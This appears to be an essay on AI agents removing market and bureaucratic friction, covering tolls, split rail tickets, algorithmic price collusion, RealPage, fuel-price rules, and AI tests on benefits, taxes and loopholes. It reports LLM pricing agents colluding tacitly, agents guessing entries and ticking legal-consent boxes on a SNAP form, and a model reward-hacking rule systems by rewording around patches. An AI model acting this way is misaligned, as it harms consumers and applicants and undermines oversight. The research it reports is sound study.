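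Officials had also forecast that trucks from New Jersey would avoid the zone by driving through the Bronx or Staten Island. The Hunter College analysis found no sign of this. Weekday truck traffic on the two bridges that a Bronx detour would use went from 4,057 a day to 4,013. The main reason was that the slow route through the Bronx would have saved a large truck only $3, and on some trips it cost $31 more. An agent that compared every route would also have rejected the detour.

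### Closing the free way round

Routing apps can find far fewer ways around a charge on an area than around a toll on one road. If the town in the example also charged $6, nobody would drive through it to save money. Drivers could still avoid the charge by choosing another destination, taking the train or staying at home, but discouraging some trips is part of the charge's purpose.

Charging by distance on all major roads has a similar effect. Germany began charging heavy trucks by distance on its motorways in 2005, which gave drivers a reason to use other roads. In 2018 it extended the charge to all federal trunk roads, removing the most obvious free alternatives. Local roads remained free, but they are usually slower and less suitable for trucks.

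Other remedies make the shortcut slower or harder to use. Fremont added stop signs and speed bumps and restricted turns, but the neighbourhood it was trying to protect still had heavy traffic. Such measures delay residents as much as outsiders. In the toll example, speed bumps that added 5 minutes to the trip through the town would cut morning traffic from 900 cars to 650. The trip would still take 38 minutes at that hour, because the lighter traffic would make up for the bumps, but residents who drove when the road was quiet would lose the full 5 minutes. Los Angeles had a simpler problem on Baxter Street, a steep hill where drivers following apps spun out into gardens. In 2018 the city made two blocks one-way so that through traffic could no longer drive up the hill.

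San Francisco tried to charge visitors $5 or $10 to drive down the famous winding stretch of Lombard Street. The city and the state legislature approved the plan, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying the street should be open to everyone regardless of ability to pay.

Governments can also regulate the apps. Cabannes reports that French towns can reserve some streets for residents, but only after a lot of paperwork, so the French parliament decided in 2021 to regulate navigation apps directly. France also requires the apps to share traffic data, which could help cities check whether a street is carrying through traffic. Privacy law limits how detailed those data can be.

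### Train tickets bought in pieces

In Britain, a rail fare can be higher than the combined fares for parts of the same journey. Suppose a through ticket from A to C costs £100 because the train leaves A in the morning peak. A peak ticket from A to B might cost £35, and a ticket from B to C might cost £30 because the peak is over by the time the train reaches B. A passenger who buys both pays £65 and can stay in the same seat. This is called split ticketing, and the rules allow it as long as the train stops at B.

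Finding the cheapest combination of tickets for a train journey used to take patience. A journey with ten intermediate stops can be divided in 1,024 ways, and each part may have several fares. Ticket apps, including Trainline, now search for combinations automatically and sell them as a single purchase.

Unlike a shortcut on the road, a split ticket saves each passenger the same amount however many people use one. In the example, the railway collects £96,500 if 100 of the 1,000 passengers split their tickets, and £65,000 if all of them do. Passengers have no reason to go back to the full fare, so the loss continues until the railway changes its prices.

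Fare reforms have dealt with parts of the problem. LNER, the state-owned company that runs trains between London and Edinburgh, began pricing each direction of a journey separately on most of its routes in 2023. This ended return tickets that cost barely more than a single, but it did not address the savings from splitting a journey along the way. In 2024 LNER tried removing off-peak tickets between London and a few northern cities, and offered cheaper tickets for a particular train or for trains within 70 minutes of it. Passengers who needed more flexibility could end up paying much more. Off-peak tickets remained on sale for other stations on the line, so some passengers could still save by splitting there.

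Passengers can save money by splitting tickets until no through fare is higher than the combined fares for the shorter trips that make it up. The railway can end those savings by cutting through fares, which loses revenue, or by raising fares for shorter trips, which makes local passengers pay more even though they never split a ticket.

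## Pricing algorithms and competition law

Ticket apps help buyers, but some of the pricing software that sellers use can keep prices high without any of the conduct that competition law forbids.

### Why a ban on agreements depends on friction

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Article 101 of the EU treaty forbids agreements between competitors and "concerted practices", a looser category that includes telling a rival about next month's prices. Tacit collusion, in which rivals keep prices high without any such contact, normally breaks neither law. Two petrol stations can do this by watching each other's signs. In *Brooke Group* (1993), the US Supreme Court called this process "not in itself unlawful".

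Competition law generally doesn't prohibit competitors from keeping prices high if they do so without communicating. One reason is that a judge can order competitors to stop meeting, but can hardly order a petrol station to ignore the price across the road. This gap in the law also seemed small, because people find it hard to keep prices up without talking.

Suppose two stations sell 10,000 litres a day between them. Drivers go to the cheaper one and split evenly if the prices are the same. If both charge 10 cents a litre above cost, each earns €500 a day. If one cuts its margin to 9 cents, it takes every customer and earns €900. When the other station notices, it can start a price war in which both charge 2 cents above cost and earn €100 a day each, €400 less than before the cut.

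If the rival takes a week to notice, the cut brings in an extra €2,800, and the price war has to last more than a week to make the cut unprofitable. A manager may be unwilling to keep a war going that long. If software notices within five minutes, the cut brings in about €1.40, and a six-minute war is enough. The two managers would also have to settle on the same high price, tell a deliberate cut from a mistake, and return to the high price after a war, without contacting each other.

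The ban on agreements between competitors keeps prices competitive only as long as sellers who don't communicate also fail to coordinate. By the test for dependence on friction, the ban fails once software can monitor rivals' prices and respond to them for free.

### How an algorithm learns to punish

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) showed that simple learning programs could reach high prices on their own. The programs used Q-learning, keeping a table of the long-run profit they expected from each action in each situation. Two of them competed as sellers in a simulated market, choosing among 15 prices in every round. Each situation was the pair of prices from the previous round, so each table covered 225 situations and had 3,375 entries. Neither program knew anything about the market at the start, and they could not communicate.

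Learning went roughly as follows.

1. At first each program chose prices almost at random and recorded what it earned.
2. Over time it experimented less and more often chose the price with the highest entry.
3. Suppose both programs had been charging a high price and one tried a lower one. It earned more in that round. But its rival now faced a new situation, in which its own table favoured a low price, so the first program's profits fell in the next round. Its entry for cutting the price therefore sank below its entry for leaving the price alone.
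4. After a round of low prices, both tables favoured slightly higher ones, and the programs climbed back step by step.

In this market the competitive price was about 1.47 and a monopolist would have charged about 1.92. The programs typically earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit a monopoly would have made. To check that punishment was keeping prices high, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its price in the next round, and both returned to roughly the old price within a few more rounds. Prices were much lower when the programs gave little weight to future profits, which weakened the deterrent effect of punishment. The result also held when the sellers had different costs and when there were more than two, though profits fell as sellers joined.

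### Language models get there faster

The programs took about 850,000 rounds on average to learn. A German petrol station that changed its price 20 times a day would need more than a century to go through that many. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) adds that a competitor may be able to exploit such programs. A firm could train its program in a simulation first, but the simulation would have to resemble the real market and rivals.

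Large language models don't need this training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had them set prices in markets like Calvano's. In each round an agent saw past prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written earlier. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion. Within a few hundred rounds the agents charged well above the competitive price.

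The agents' prices depended on phrases in their instructions that a shop owner might write without much thought. The agents charged more when the instructions warned against undermining profitability, and less when the instructions said that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Fish and colleagues found that part of the difference came from a concern about price wars, which the agents cited in their written plans as a reason not to cut prices.

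Later experiments have used stronger models. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) tested nine model families in markets with two sellers and scored each round on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a median score above 1 under both sets of instructions, so it usually charged more than a profit-maximizing monopolist would. GPT-5's median was 0.54 under one set of instructions, and its prices came close to the monopoly price for periods before sliding back. Claude Haiku 4.5 had occasional, brief price wars.

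Most of the open-source models priced below the competitive level. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, sold below cost in most runs under one set of instructions. The models that colluded were the larger commercial ones, which a firm would be more likely to use to set prices.

The study's main conclusion is that reading the agents' written reasoning cannot detect the collusion. This is a problem for authorities that hope to use such reasoning as evidence, as they would an incriminating email. An agent can honestly write that it is keeping its price steady to protect its profits, and a human manager could lawfully think the same.

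### What breaks the collusion

Real markets differ from these simulations in several important ways. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) varied the number and type of sellers.

| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| 2 language-model agents | 22% |
| 3 language-model agents | 36% |
| 4 language-model agents | 11% |
| 5 language-model agents | 3% |
| Language-model and Q-learning agents together | About none |

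With three agents, the price rose further but took longer to settle. With five, the effect mostly disappeared. When language-model agents faced Q-learning programs, they did not reach lasting collusion within 1,000 rounds, because the Q-learning programs could not interpret the language-model agents' attempts to signal a high price.

This is a serious limit for an online shop with fifty competitors. It matters less for petrol stations, since a driver may have only two or three within easy reach, and in trades where most sellers buy their software from the same supplier. A mixture of software also protects buyers only while it lasts. If sellers earn more from one kind of agent when their competitors use it too, they have a reason to converge on it.

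The agents' sensitivity to the wording of their instructions is also a concern. A firm that tries ten versions of its instructions and keeps the most profitable will tend to choose one that leads to collusion, provided its competitors' agents would also keep prices high. This can happen without anyone at the firm intending or noticing it. A competition authority would struggle to list which phrases to ban.

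Some economists also doubt that the older Q-learning programs were colluding. Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov argue in *Collusion by Mistake* that such programs can end up at high prices because they stop experimenting too early, and that better algorithms might compete harder. Customers pay the same high price under either explanation, but the explanation affects what to expect from better algorithms. The language-model results so far suggest that more capable sellers don't go back to competing on their own.

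### Petrol stations in Germany

The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. German stations have had to report their prices to a public database almost in real time since 2013, so economists can follow every change. No list shows which stations use the software, so Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for stations whose behaviour changed abruptly, for example in how often they changed prices and how quickly they responded to a rival's changes. Most of these abrupt changes came around 2017.

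A station that buys pricing software may differ from its neighbours in other ways, perhaps because its owner is more ambitious. Assad and colleagues therefore used decisions at the brand's headquarters to predict whether a station adopted the software, since a headquarters that buys for hundreds of stations is unlikely to be reacting to business at any one of them.

In an early working paper, Assad and colleagues reported that adoption raised profit margins by 9%, but only at stations with local competition. In markets with two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted and rose by 28% if both did. Margins began to rise only about a year after both had adopted, which would fit software that learns gradually.

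The comparisons help answer the main objection, that the researchers inferred which stations had adopted the software and may have mislabelled some. Such errors would usually make a difference between the groups look smaller, and would be unlikely to produce one that appears only when both competitors adopt. If the software had simply predicted demand better, or if brands had made other improvements at the same time, monopoly stations should have gained as well.

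The study cannot show how the stations came to charge more. Clark and Ershov (2023), in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, point out that one software supplier could act as a hub for all the firms that use its product. The price data would look alike whether two stations' programs learned separately or both stations took advice from the same supplier, but the law treats these cases very differently.

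### RealPage

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage* (2026), landlords gave the company private information about flats coming on to the market, rents and discounts. RealPage used this information to suggest rents and had several ways of getting property managers to accept the suggestions automatically. The White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated in 2024 that pricing software cost tenants in buildings that used it an average of about $70 a month.

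In this case, the rivals had supplied the data, so the software did not need to predict their plans from public prices, and no program had to learn how to punish a competitor. Prosecutors therefore had an exchange of information between competitors, and contracts that proved it.

The federal government sued RealPage in 2024 and announced a settlement in November 2025. The company paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing (Fortune, 2025). It agreed to stop using competitors' private data when it recommends rents and to stop training its models on active leases, according to MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026). It also agreed to end the market surveys it had used to gather such information, ProPublica reports. A judge in North Carolina has since approved the settlement, according to WSOC-TV.

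Renters got more from their own lawsuits against RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and managers. In October 2026 a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). Around the same time, a court refused to throw out the case that Illinois and other states are still pursuing against RealPage. LivCor, a landlord owned by Blackstone, settled with the states for $7 million. A judge cancelled the March 2027 date for the District of Columbia's jury trial, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

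Critics object that the federal settlement still lets RealPage use public data. One told Common Dreams that fixing prices with public data is still price fixing. Most rents are advertised, and an AI agent could collect a whole city's listings every morning. If the public data are good enough to support high rents, RealPage and its customers have lost little under the settlement.

### The law in late 2026

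| How sellers reach a high price | Example | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| They agree, and software carries out the agreement | Online poster sellers, one of whom pleaded guilty in the US in 2015 | Illegal |
| Shared software pools their private data | RealPage, as the government alleged | Open to challenge as an unlawful exchange; defendants have mostly settled |
| Shared software uses public data | RealPage after the settlement | Disputed, and depends on the state |
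| Each seller's own software learns alone | The experiments with Q-learning and language models | Generally lawful |

American courts have not accepted that using the same software is enough to prove an agreement. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), guests accused Las Vegas hotels of keeping room rates high by licensing the same pricing program. The federal appeals court for the western states ruled for the hotels because each had bought the software independently and the guests' appeal did not rely on any pooling of confidential data.

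Two states have changed their laws. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, covers any "common pricing algorithm", defined as a method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to influence a price. The definition does not exempt public data. The law prohibits using such a method as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and pressuring someone into adopting the price it recommends. It also makes lawsuits easier to start, because a plaintiff's complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent decisions by the defendants.

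Two shops that each gave the same commercial language model the other's prices might well be using a common pricing algorithm under this definition, but they would break the California law only if they had agreed to something or somebody had pressured them.

New York's law took effect in December 2025 and applies only to housing. It covers software that collects information from two or more landlords, analyses it and recommends rents or lease terms. The law treats landlords who knowingly or recklessly set rents based on these recommendations as having agreed not to compete. This nearly removes the need to prove an agreement, but the law does not clearly cover a landlord whose own AI agent reads neighbouring landlords' advertisements.

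In Germany, the competition authority can act without finding an agreement between competitors. Under a new law, the *Kraftstoffmaßnahmenpaket* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), it can order almost any remedy if it finds a serious and lasting disturbance of competition and its other powers seem insufficient. Uniform behaviour among competitors can count as such a disturbance. The law also bars powerful fuel wholesalers from charging prices unreasonably far above cost and requires them to prove their costs.

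### Slowing petrol prices down

Some governments have tried to restore friction by limiting when sellers may raise prices. Since 2011 Austria has normally let petrol stations raise prices only once a day, at noon, though they can cut them at any time. Germany adopted the same rule on 1 April 2026, with fines of up to €100,000, after the war in Iran pushed up fuel prices. German stations had been changing prices more than 20 times a day.

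*Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* (Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues, 2026) compared margins at about 15,000 German stations in the two weeks before and after the change. Prices peaked once a day instead of seven or eight times, and drivers could rely on finding the lowest prices in the late morning. But average margins on petrol rose by 5 to 6 cents a litre. The estimated rise for diesel was 2 to 3 cents, but this was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Small and independent stations raised their margins about a cent more than the large chains did.

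Limiting price increases can discourage price cuts. A station that lowered its price at five in the afternoon used to be able to raise it again at eight, but now it has to wait until noon the next day. Raising prices has also become safer because all stations can do it at the same minute, whereas the first to do so used to lose customers until the others followed. The rule does not slow punishment of a station that undercuts its rivals, because they only need to cut their own prices.

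The estimate covers a short period, and Jung and colleagues had no unaffected stations for comparison because every German station came under the rule on the same day. Fuel markets were also in turmoil at the time, and the effect shrank over the two weeks. Still, according to Autohaus' *12-Uhr-Regel*, a government evaluation in June also concluded that fuel had probably not become cheaper, though stations now changed prices only six or seven times a day. By December, most participants at a ministry meeting on the law wanted to abolish the noon rule, according to the Bundestag's *Forderungen nach Abschaffung der 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen* (2026).

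Austria went further in March 2026 and decided to allow price increases only three times a week. The economist Justus Haucap, one of Jung's co-authors, warned the German parliament against following this example. His *Stellungnahme für die Anhörung im Ausschuss für Wirtschaft und Energie* (2026) argues that sellers coordinate more easily when prices change less often, and that stations unable to react to daily swings in wholesale prices will charge extra for the risk. The stricter limit seems to have been temporary, since *Benzinpreis ist am Freitag wieder gestiegen* (Michaeler, 2026) reports that by October Austrian stations were again raising prices at noon every day.

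Haucap prefers another part of the Austrian system, one that Germany left out. Austria's official price comparison lists only the cheaper half of stations, so stations have to compete for a place on it. This also works only if friction keeps drivers from looking beyond the list. Private apps already show more prices, and an AI agent that checked every station would make the list irrelevant.

### Agents that shop

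Agents that compare every price for buyers could instead encourage sellers to cut prices. In the example of the two stations, every driver went to the cheaper one. If only a fifth of drivers compared prices, a station that cut its margin from 10 cents to 9 would gain 1,000 litres and earn €540 a day instead of €500. If every driver had an agent, it would earn €900. Shopping agents would therefore raise the daily gain from the cut from €40 to €400.

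But the other station's software can still respond to a price cut in five minutes. The station that cuts its price therefore gains about €1.40 with shopping agents and 14 cents without them, and neither gain is worth a price war. Faster comparison by buyers does little to encourage price cuts when sellers can retaliate just as fast.

Public price lists raise the same problem, because competitors read them too. When Chile made petrol stations post their prices online, the economist Fernando Luco found that their margins rose by about 10% on average, and by less in areas where drivers searched more.

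Buyers would gain more from agents that pooled their orders and asked for sealed offers. Suppose an agent acting for 500 households asks both stations to bid for a month's fuel, 50,000 litres in all. A station that wins with a price 9 cents a litre above cost earns €4,500, compared with €2,500 if the two share the business at 10 cents. Its rival learns of the cut only after losing the order and cannot respond until the next month. Large buyers have long used tenders this way, and agents could organise them for households, though they would suit heating oil or electricity better than petrol.

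Companies are already preparing for agents on both sides of a sale. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) cites a blueprint from Anthropic for building shopping agents and merchant agents with its Claude models. But current agents may not bargain well. In Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market, shopping agents strongly tended to accept the first offer they received, so sellers gained more from responding quickly than from offering a better price or quality.

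Sellers can also try to keep shopping agents out. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity to stop its browser from shopping on Amazon for users.

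## Tests of AI on application forms and statutes

How much friction an AI agent removes depends on whether it can find the right form for a benefit or tax return, fill it in correctly and send it, and whether it can find gaps in the law that help people avoid tax. Researchers have tested both abilities in recent years, mostly on American food stamps and taxes.

Results from tests of AI on benefit rules go out of date quickly. In August and September 2025 Propel, a company that makes an app for people on food stamps, asked 44 AI models whether someone with $10,000 in the bank could qualify. In 37 states and Washington DC, savings don't matter for most applicants. Propel's *AI Models Are Getting Dramatically Better at Complex Policy Questions* reports that GPT-3.5, one of the earliest models tested, said the savings might rule the person out. An answer like that adds friction, because eligible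 people who believe it will not apply. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, both from 2025, explained that eligibility depended on the state and named the 13 states that still had a limit. Scores from older models therefore set only a minimum for what current ones can do.

### Two agents and a food-stamp application

Propel also tried two agents that ordinary subscribers can use, ChatGPT Agent and Claude Cowork, on California's and Florida's online applications for food stamps (officially SNAP). Propel's *Can AI Agents Help People Apply for SNAP?* is undated and doesn't name the underlying models, but the trial can be dated to 2026 from the products used.

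The staff invented an applicant with about the simplest circumstances possible. She was single, lived alone, had no income, paid $1,000 a month in rent and had $5,000 in a bank account. They told the agents to fill in the form but not submit it.

ChatGPT and Claude both found the right website and the right programme, but neither finished the form within an hour without help. ChatGPT was slow, clicked in the wrong places and repeated the same steps. Claude could not operate a drop-down menu on the Florida site and tried to get past it by running its own code. This froze the page, and Propel's staff had to start again.

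The wrong entries would have done more harm than the delays. The invented phone number had one digit too many. Only Claude noticed, but both agents entered the first ten digits and carried on. An office with a wrong number may be unable to reach the applicant for the interview. The form also required a Social Security number, which the staff had not supplied. ChatGPT wrote that the applicant didn't have one and would provide it later, while Claude wrote that she had applied for one. Both ticked the box confirming that she had read a statement of legal terms.

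Claude caught one mistake that a tired applicant might miss, pointing out that the balance in a screenshot of a bank statement differed from the balance on the form.

This was an informal trial with one invented household, and better agents will learn to use drop-down menus. Guessing is a different problem, because the agents could have asked. The applicant signs the form and is responsible for what the agent wrote on it. If she has to watch the screen for an hour and check every entry, she also saves much less of the five hours an application usually takes.

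Both websites also let users submit a nearly empty form, which is enough to start the agency's 30-day clock. Both agents continued with the form after they could have submitted it.

### Advice on the rules

Many people who might claim food stamps need advice before they apply. For its *Public Benefits Bench*, Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, wrote 459 scenarios that such people might ask about, and specialists in food-stamp policy checked the marking criteria. The benchmark covers only questions and answers, so a good score doesn't mean that a model can complete an application.

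On 12 October 2026 Claude Opus 5 led with 77%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 75%. In June the best score had been 68%, from Claude Opus 4.8. Newer models do not always score higher, as GPT-6 Sol scored 57% and the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 67%.

In the June study, Vals AI tested each model in four ways. On average, models met 28% of the criteria when they had to answer at once from memory. The average was 33% with web search, 53% with follow-up questions to the user, and 58% with both. People leave out facts that decide their case, such as who they share meals with, so the model's questions have to target those facts.

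Models did worst on questions that depended on how a local office works, such as how to rebook a missed interview. Offices often don't publish this information, so a more capable model would lack it too. Claimants will still have to phone the office or have an agent call for them.

The price of advice is falling towards zero. Opus 5 took half an hour and cost about $4 per scenario, but MiMo V2.6 Pro scored 69% for 8 cents. A charity or company could offer advice of that standard to millions of people, though about a third of it would fail the specialists' criteria.

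### Reaching the government's website

An agent that knows the rules still has to find the right page. In *RADAR*, World Bank researchers Jordan, Peixoto and Ramos-Maqueda (2026) tested this in 166 countries in the first half of 2026. They asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and a DeepSeek model about 20 public services, such as renewing a driving licence. They then had agents built on models from the same four companies find out how to obtain a birth certificate online. The agents stopped at any login page.

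On a scale of 0 to 10, the chatbots' answers averaged about 7.8 and the agents about 5.5. The chatbots scored higher than the average agent in every country. The gap was no smaller in rich countries than in poor ones, and was widest in Saudi Arabia and South Africa. Portals that assemble their pages inside the user's browser were harder for agents to read, and some sites blocked automated visitors. Estonia had the best overall score.

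These scores are not success rates. The chatbots earned marks for citing official sources, and nobody checked whether their answers were true. The agents graded their own attempts, and another model reviewed the logs. The results for birth certificates may also not apply to other documents, which could be easier or harder to obtain.

The agents stopped at the login page, so Jordan and colleagues did not test the steps that cause most of the friction in claiming a benefit. They think some of that friction should stay, because logins, payments and identity checks protect people from fraud. They recommend making information pages easier for agents to use and treating those checks separately. A government that wanted fewer claims could use the same security argument to justify keeping its whole site hard for agents to navigate.

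### Complete tax returns

In July 2025, AI models could not reliably work out a simple American tax return. In *TaxCalcBench*, Bock, Molisee and colleagues (2025) gave models the complete information for 51 invented taxpayers and checked the main lines of each return. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got all of those lines right on 32% of the returns, and Claude Opus 4 did so on 27%. The researchers worked for Column Tax, which sells tax-calculation software, so they had an interest in showing that people still need such software, but later tests support their result.

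Many of the mistakes were small. People with taxable income below $100,000 have to look up their tax in an official table, which differs by a few dollars from what the percentage rates give. In one case Claude Opus 4 used the rates and got $2,789 instead of $2,792. When errors of up to $5 a line were allowed, Gemini's score rose to 52%. Other mistakes were larger, especially in credits with complicated eligibility rules, such as the one for low earners.

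In October 2026, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law And Order*, tested newer models on the same benchmark, updated for 2025 taxes.

| Model | Date of test | On its own | With web search | Writing and correcting a program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | July 2025 | 32% | – | – |
| GPT-6 | October 2026 | 38% | 66% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October 2026 | 40% | 64% | 95% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | October 2026 | 40% | 48% | 92.5% |

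On their own, the new models did only slightly better than Gemini had, although they also had to handle changes that Congress made to the tax code in 2025. They got about 83% of individual lines right. If mistakes fell at random, a model with that accuracy would complete ten lines without a mistake only 16% of the time. But 40% of whole returns were correct, so the mistakes must be concentrated in some of the returns, partly because a wrong figure carries through to every line that depends on it.

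The models did far better when they wrote a program to do the calculation, with a small function for each box on the form. The researchers ran the program on sample returns with known answers, and the model rewrote the parts that gave wrong answers. The researchers then tested the finished program on returns the model had not seen. The table gives results for the better of two correction methods. Judging by the percentages, the researchers probably used about 50 returns for the models on their own and 40 for the programs, so the columns may not be exactly comparable.

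A model has to write such a program only once a year, and anyone can then use it at almost no cost. By comparison, Direct File took the government more than two years and $16 million to build, according to Han and colleagues. But everyone who uses a program is exposed to its mistakes. A program that GPT-5.5 wrote for 2024 returns got the refund line wrong, so it failed on every return with a refund. The test returns covered only 73% of the paths through the forms, so a program could get a perfect score without being tested on some unusual circumstances.

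In both studies, the taxpayer's papers were already complete and in order. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, made the task more realistic by having a simulated taxpayer hold back facts until the agent asked for them. Claude Opus 5.5 got every checked field right in 64% of cases, the most of any model. Claude Fable 5.1 reached the correct final outcome most often, in 82% of cases. Fable 5.1 also had the top score, 78%, on the 193 questions in Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench*, where each question cost about $13 and took about half an hour.

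The AI assistants that tax companies offered in the 2026 filing season need to find out the facts, and the models in the DAPLab test could still make mistakes at that step. The assistants can leave the calculations to the companies' existing software.

### Inventing tax schemes

Testing whether AI can find loopholes is harder than testing whether it can fill in forms, because an expert has to judge whether each loophole works. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) sets out 36 known American tax-avoidance schemes step by step and uses them for three tasks. Most of the schemes came from a public list of transactions that the tax authority regards as abusive. Each took a specialist at least nine hours to reconstruct and check, and many such lawyers charge more than $1,000 an hour.

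The first task was to judge whether a scheme would work. The researchers changed one step in each of 36 schemes so that the scheme was bound to fail, then asked models from spring 2025 whether it might still be viable. OpenAI's o3 wrongly said yes for 12, Gemini 2.5 Pro for 14 and Claude Sonnet 4 for 20. None of the three called any altered scheme correct, but only because the researchers had kept rewording the schemes until none did.

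Next, the models had to supply a missing step. The best of them earned full marks on slightly more than half of 144 steps.

In the last task, two models from 2024, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had to devise a whole scheme from a taxpayer's situation, a goal and the relevant extracts of law. A tax expert judged that 11 of o1-preview's 36 schemes would work, as would 7 of Claude's.

One of o1-preview's schemes appears to be new. It relies on how a certain kind of investment fund divides gains and losses among its members. The researchers searched court decisions and tax-authority documents and found nothing like it. They also thought the model was unlikely to have seen it in private papers, since advisers guard their plans closely.

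The prompts were built from known schemes, so they pointed the models to the few relevant provisions among hundreds of thousands of pages of tax law. That made the task easier than finding a loophole without such hints. But o1-preview is now more than two years old, and current models would probably do better.

Fifty-four of the 72 schemes did not work, and the models were poor at identifying them. When newer models graded some of the schemes, their grades matched the expert's only loosely (a correlation of 0.48 at best, where 1 is perfect agreement). An agent that produces a hundred ideas in an hour does not save a taxpayer much if a lawyer must check each one, so checking is the friction that remains for complicated schemes.

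Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025), in *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?*, looked for loopholes by calculation. They translated about a dozen legal provisions into code and described a company that earns money from a patent in four countries. Their program then tried thousands of ways to divide the company into subsidiaries. Total sales were the same in every arrangement, so a neutral tax system would leave roughly the same profit in each. The program ranked the arrangements by profit after tax and looked for sudden jumps, which suggest that an arrangement exploits some rule. The most profitable group relied on Dutch provisions behind the "Dutch sandwich", part of a well-known scheme that multinationals used from about 2000 to 2020.

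The researchers had chosen the scheme in advance and included the laws that made it possible, so the program showed only that the method works on a case with a known answer. Translating laws into code by hand is expensive. The tax programs of October 2026 suggest that AI can now do some of this work, but Han and colleagues chose forms and instructions because they are more concrete than statutes.

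### Finding old loopholes again

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (June 2026) tested whether a model would find loopholes without being asked to. They built 72 simulated rule systems, 32 of them based on real regulations that officials had later amended to close loopholes. They removed the amendments and trained a model in rounds to do as well as possible under the old rules. The model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, is fairly small, with 30 billion parameters, and anyone can download it.

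1. The model read the rules, its role and the way points were awarded, and wrote several plans in ordinary language.
2. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, worked out what each plan would achieve in the simulation and gave it a score.
3. The training reinforced plans that scored well and gave nothing to plans that broke the rules.
4. When a plan succeeded by exploiting a gap, the system added a rule to close it, which the model had to obey in the next round.

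After ten rounds, the model's plans covered 61.25% of the loopholes that officials had closed in real life. In the rules for drug patents, the model found a loophole Congress had closed in 2003, then one the Supreme Court had restricted in 2013, and then others that Congress has only proposed to close.

The training made less difference than the result suggests. The same model covered 53.75% without any training when it wrote as many plans, so it already had most of the ability.

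Qwen may have remembered some of the loopholes, since they were public. To test this, the researchers used 20 rule systems set in invented worlds, each with a planted loophole. The untrained model covered 61% of these loopholes and the trained model 52%, so memory can't be the whole explanation.

The figures are also somewhat generous. A plan could earn credit for a loophole by mentioning it briefly, and a single plan for cheap air travel counted towards nine of the ten known loopholes in airline tickets. People who checked a sample of 100 decisions by the AI judge agreed with 93. They checked whether a plan used the same gap as the real loophole, not whether the plan would have worked.

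### What patching achieved

Liu and colleagues ran five of the historical rule systems for 100 rounds to find out whether patching would eventually leave nothing to exploit.

| Rules | Loopholes found | Rules added | Known loopholes covered | Plans that passed in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government purchasing | 46 | 42 | 80% | 0% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 70% | 17% |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 30% | 0% |
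| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 70% | 0% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 80% | 0% |

The model kept finding new loopholes. Often the rule added as a patch banned a plan's wording but not its mechanism, and the next plan used the same mechanism in wording that complied. The researchers conclude that the cycle of patching and exploiting does not settle down.

The paper's results can also be read more hopefully, because patching loopholes made the search for new ones less rewarding, even though it did not stop it. The most profitable plan appeared within the first 13 rounds in three of the five systems and by round 50 in the other two. Later loopholes were worth less, and by the last round no plan passed in four of the systems.

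Closing the loopholes took as many as 58 extra rules, and a real rulebook that grew that much would burden everyone who had to follow it. Some of the added rules may also have blocked honest behaviour, which the scores would not show. Officials take years to close a loophole that the system closed between rounds. The 2003 patent reform, for example, came almost two decades after the law it amended.

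When the researchers multiplied the points lost for bad outcomes by 20, the model took longer to find its first loophole but still found most of the known ones.

### From a plan to a tax saving

Blair-Stanek and colleagues call a tax scheme viable if it has a reasonable legal basis and correct if it would win in court. Disclosing a viable scheme can protect the taxpayer from penalties. Many schemes that people use are viable but not correct, and their users hope that nobody will audit them.

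That hope is often justified. Suppose a plan saves $1,000 in tax, has a 30% chance of surviving in court, and the tax authority audits 1% of the people who use it. The taxpayer then has a 0.7% chance of having to repay the $1,000. Even with a 20% penalty on top, the expected cost is only $8.40, apart from interest and the trouble of an audit. A weak plan is therefore worth trying for anyone willing to gamble, and people have mostly held back because they had no such plan. If agents offered one to millions of taxpayers, the authority could check only a small fraction of them one by one. It could instead look for returns that all use the same plan, which would be easier to find if many people got it from the same software.

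Many schemes also require money and willing partners. Half of the 36 schemes in the test concerned partnerships, corporations or international tax. The new scheme from o1-preview needs other investors to take on most of a taxable gain, and an agent cannot supply those investors. Fratrič and colleagues avoided this difficulty by assuming that one owner controlled every company in the simulation. One person with an ordinary budget can, however, use the loopholes in airline tickets and credit cards.

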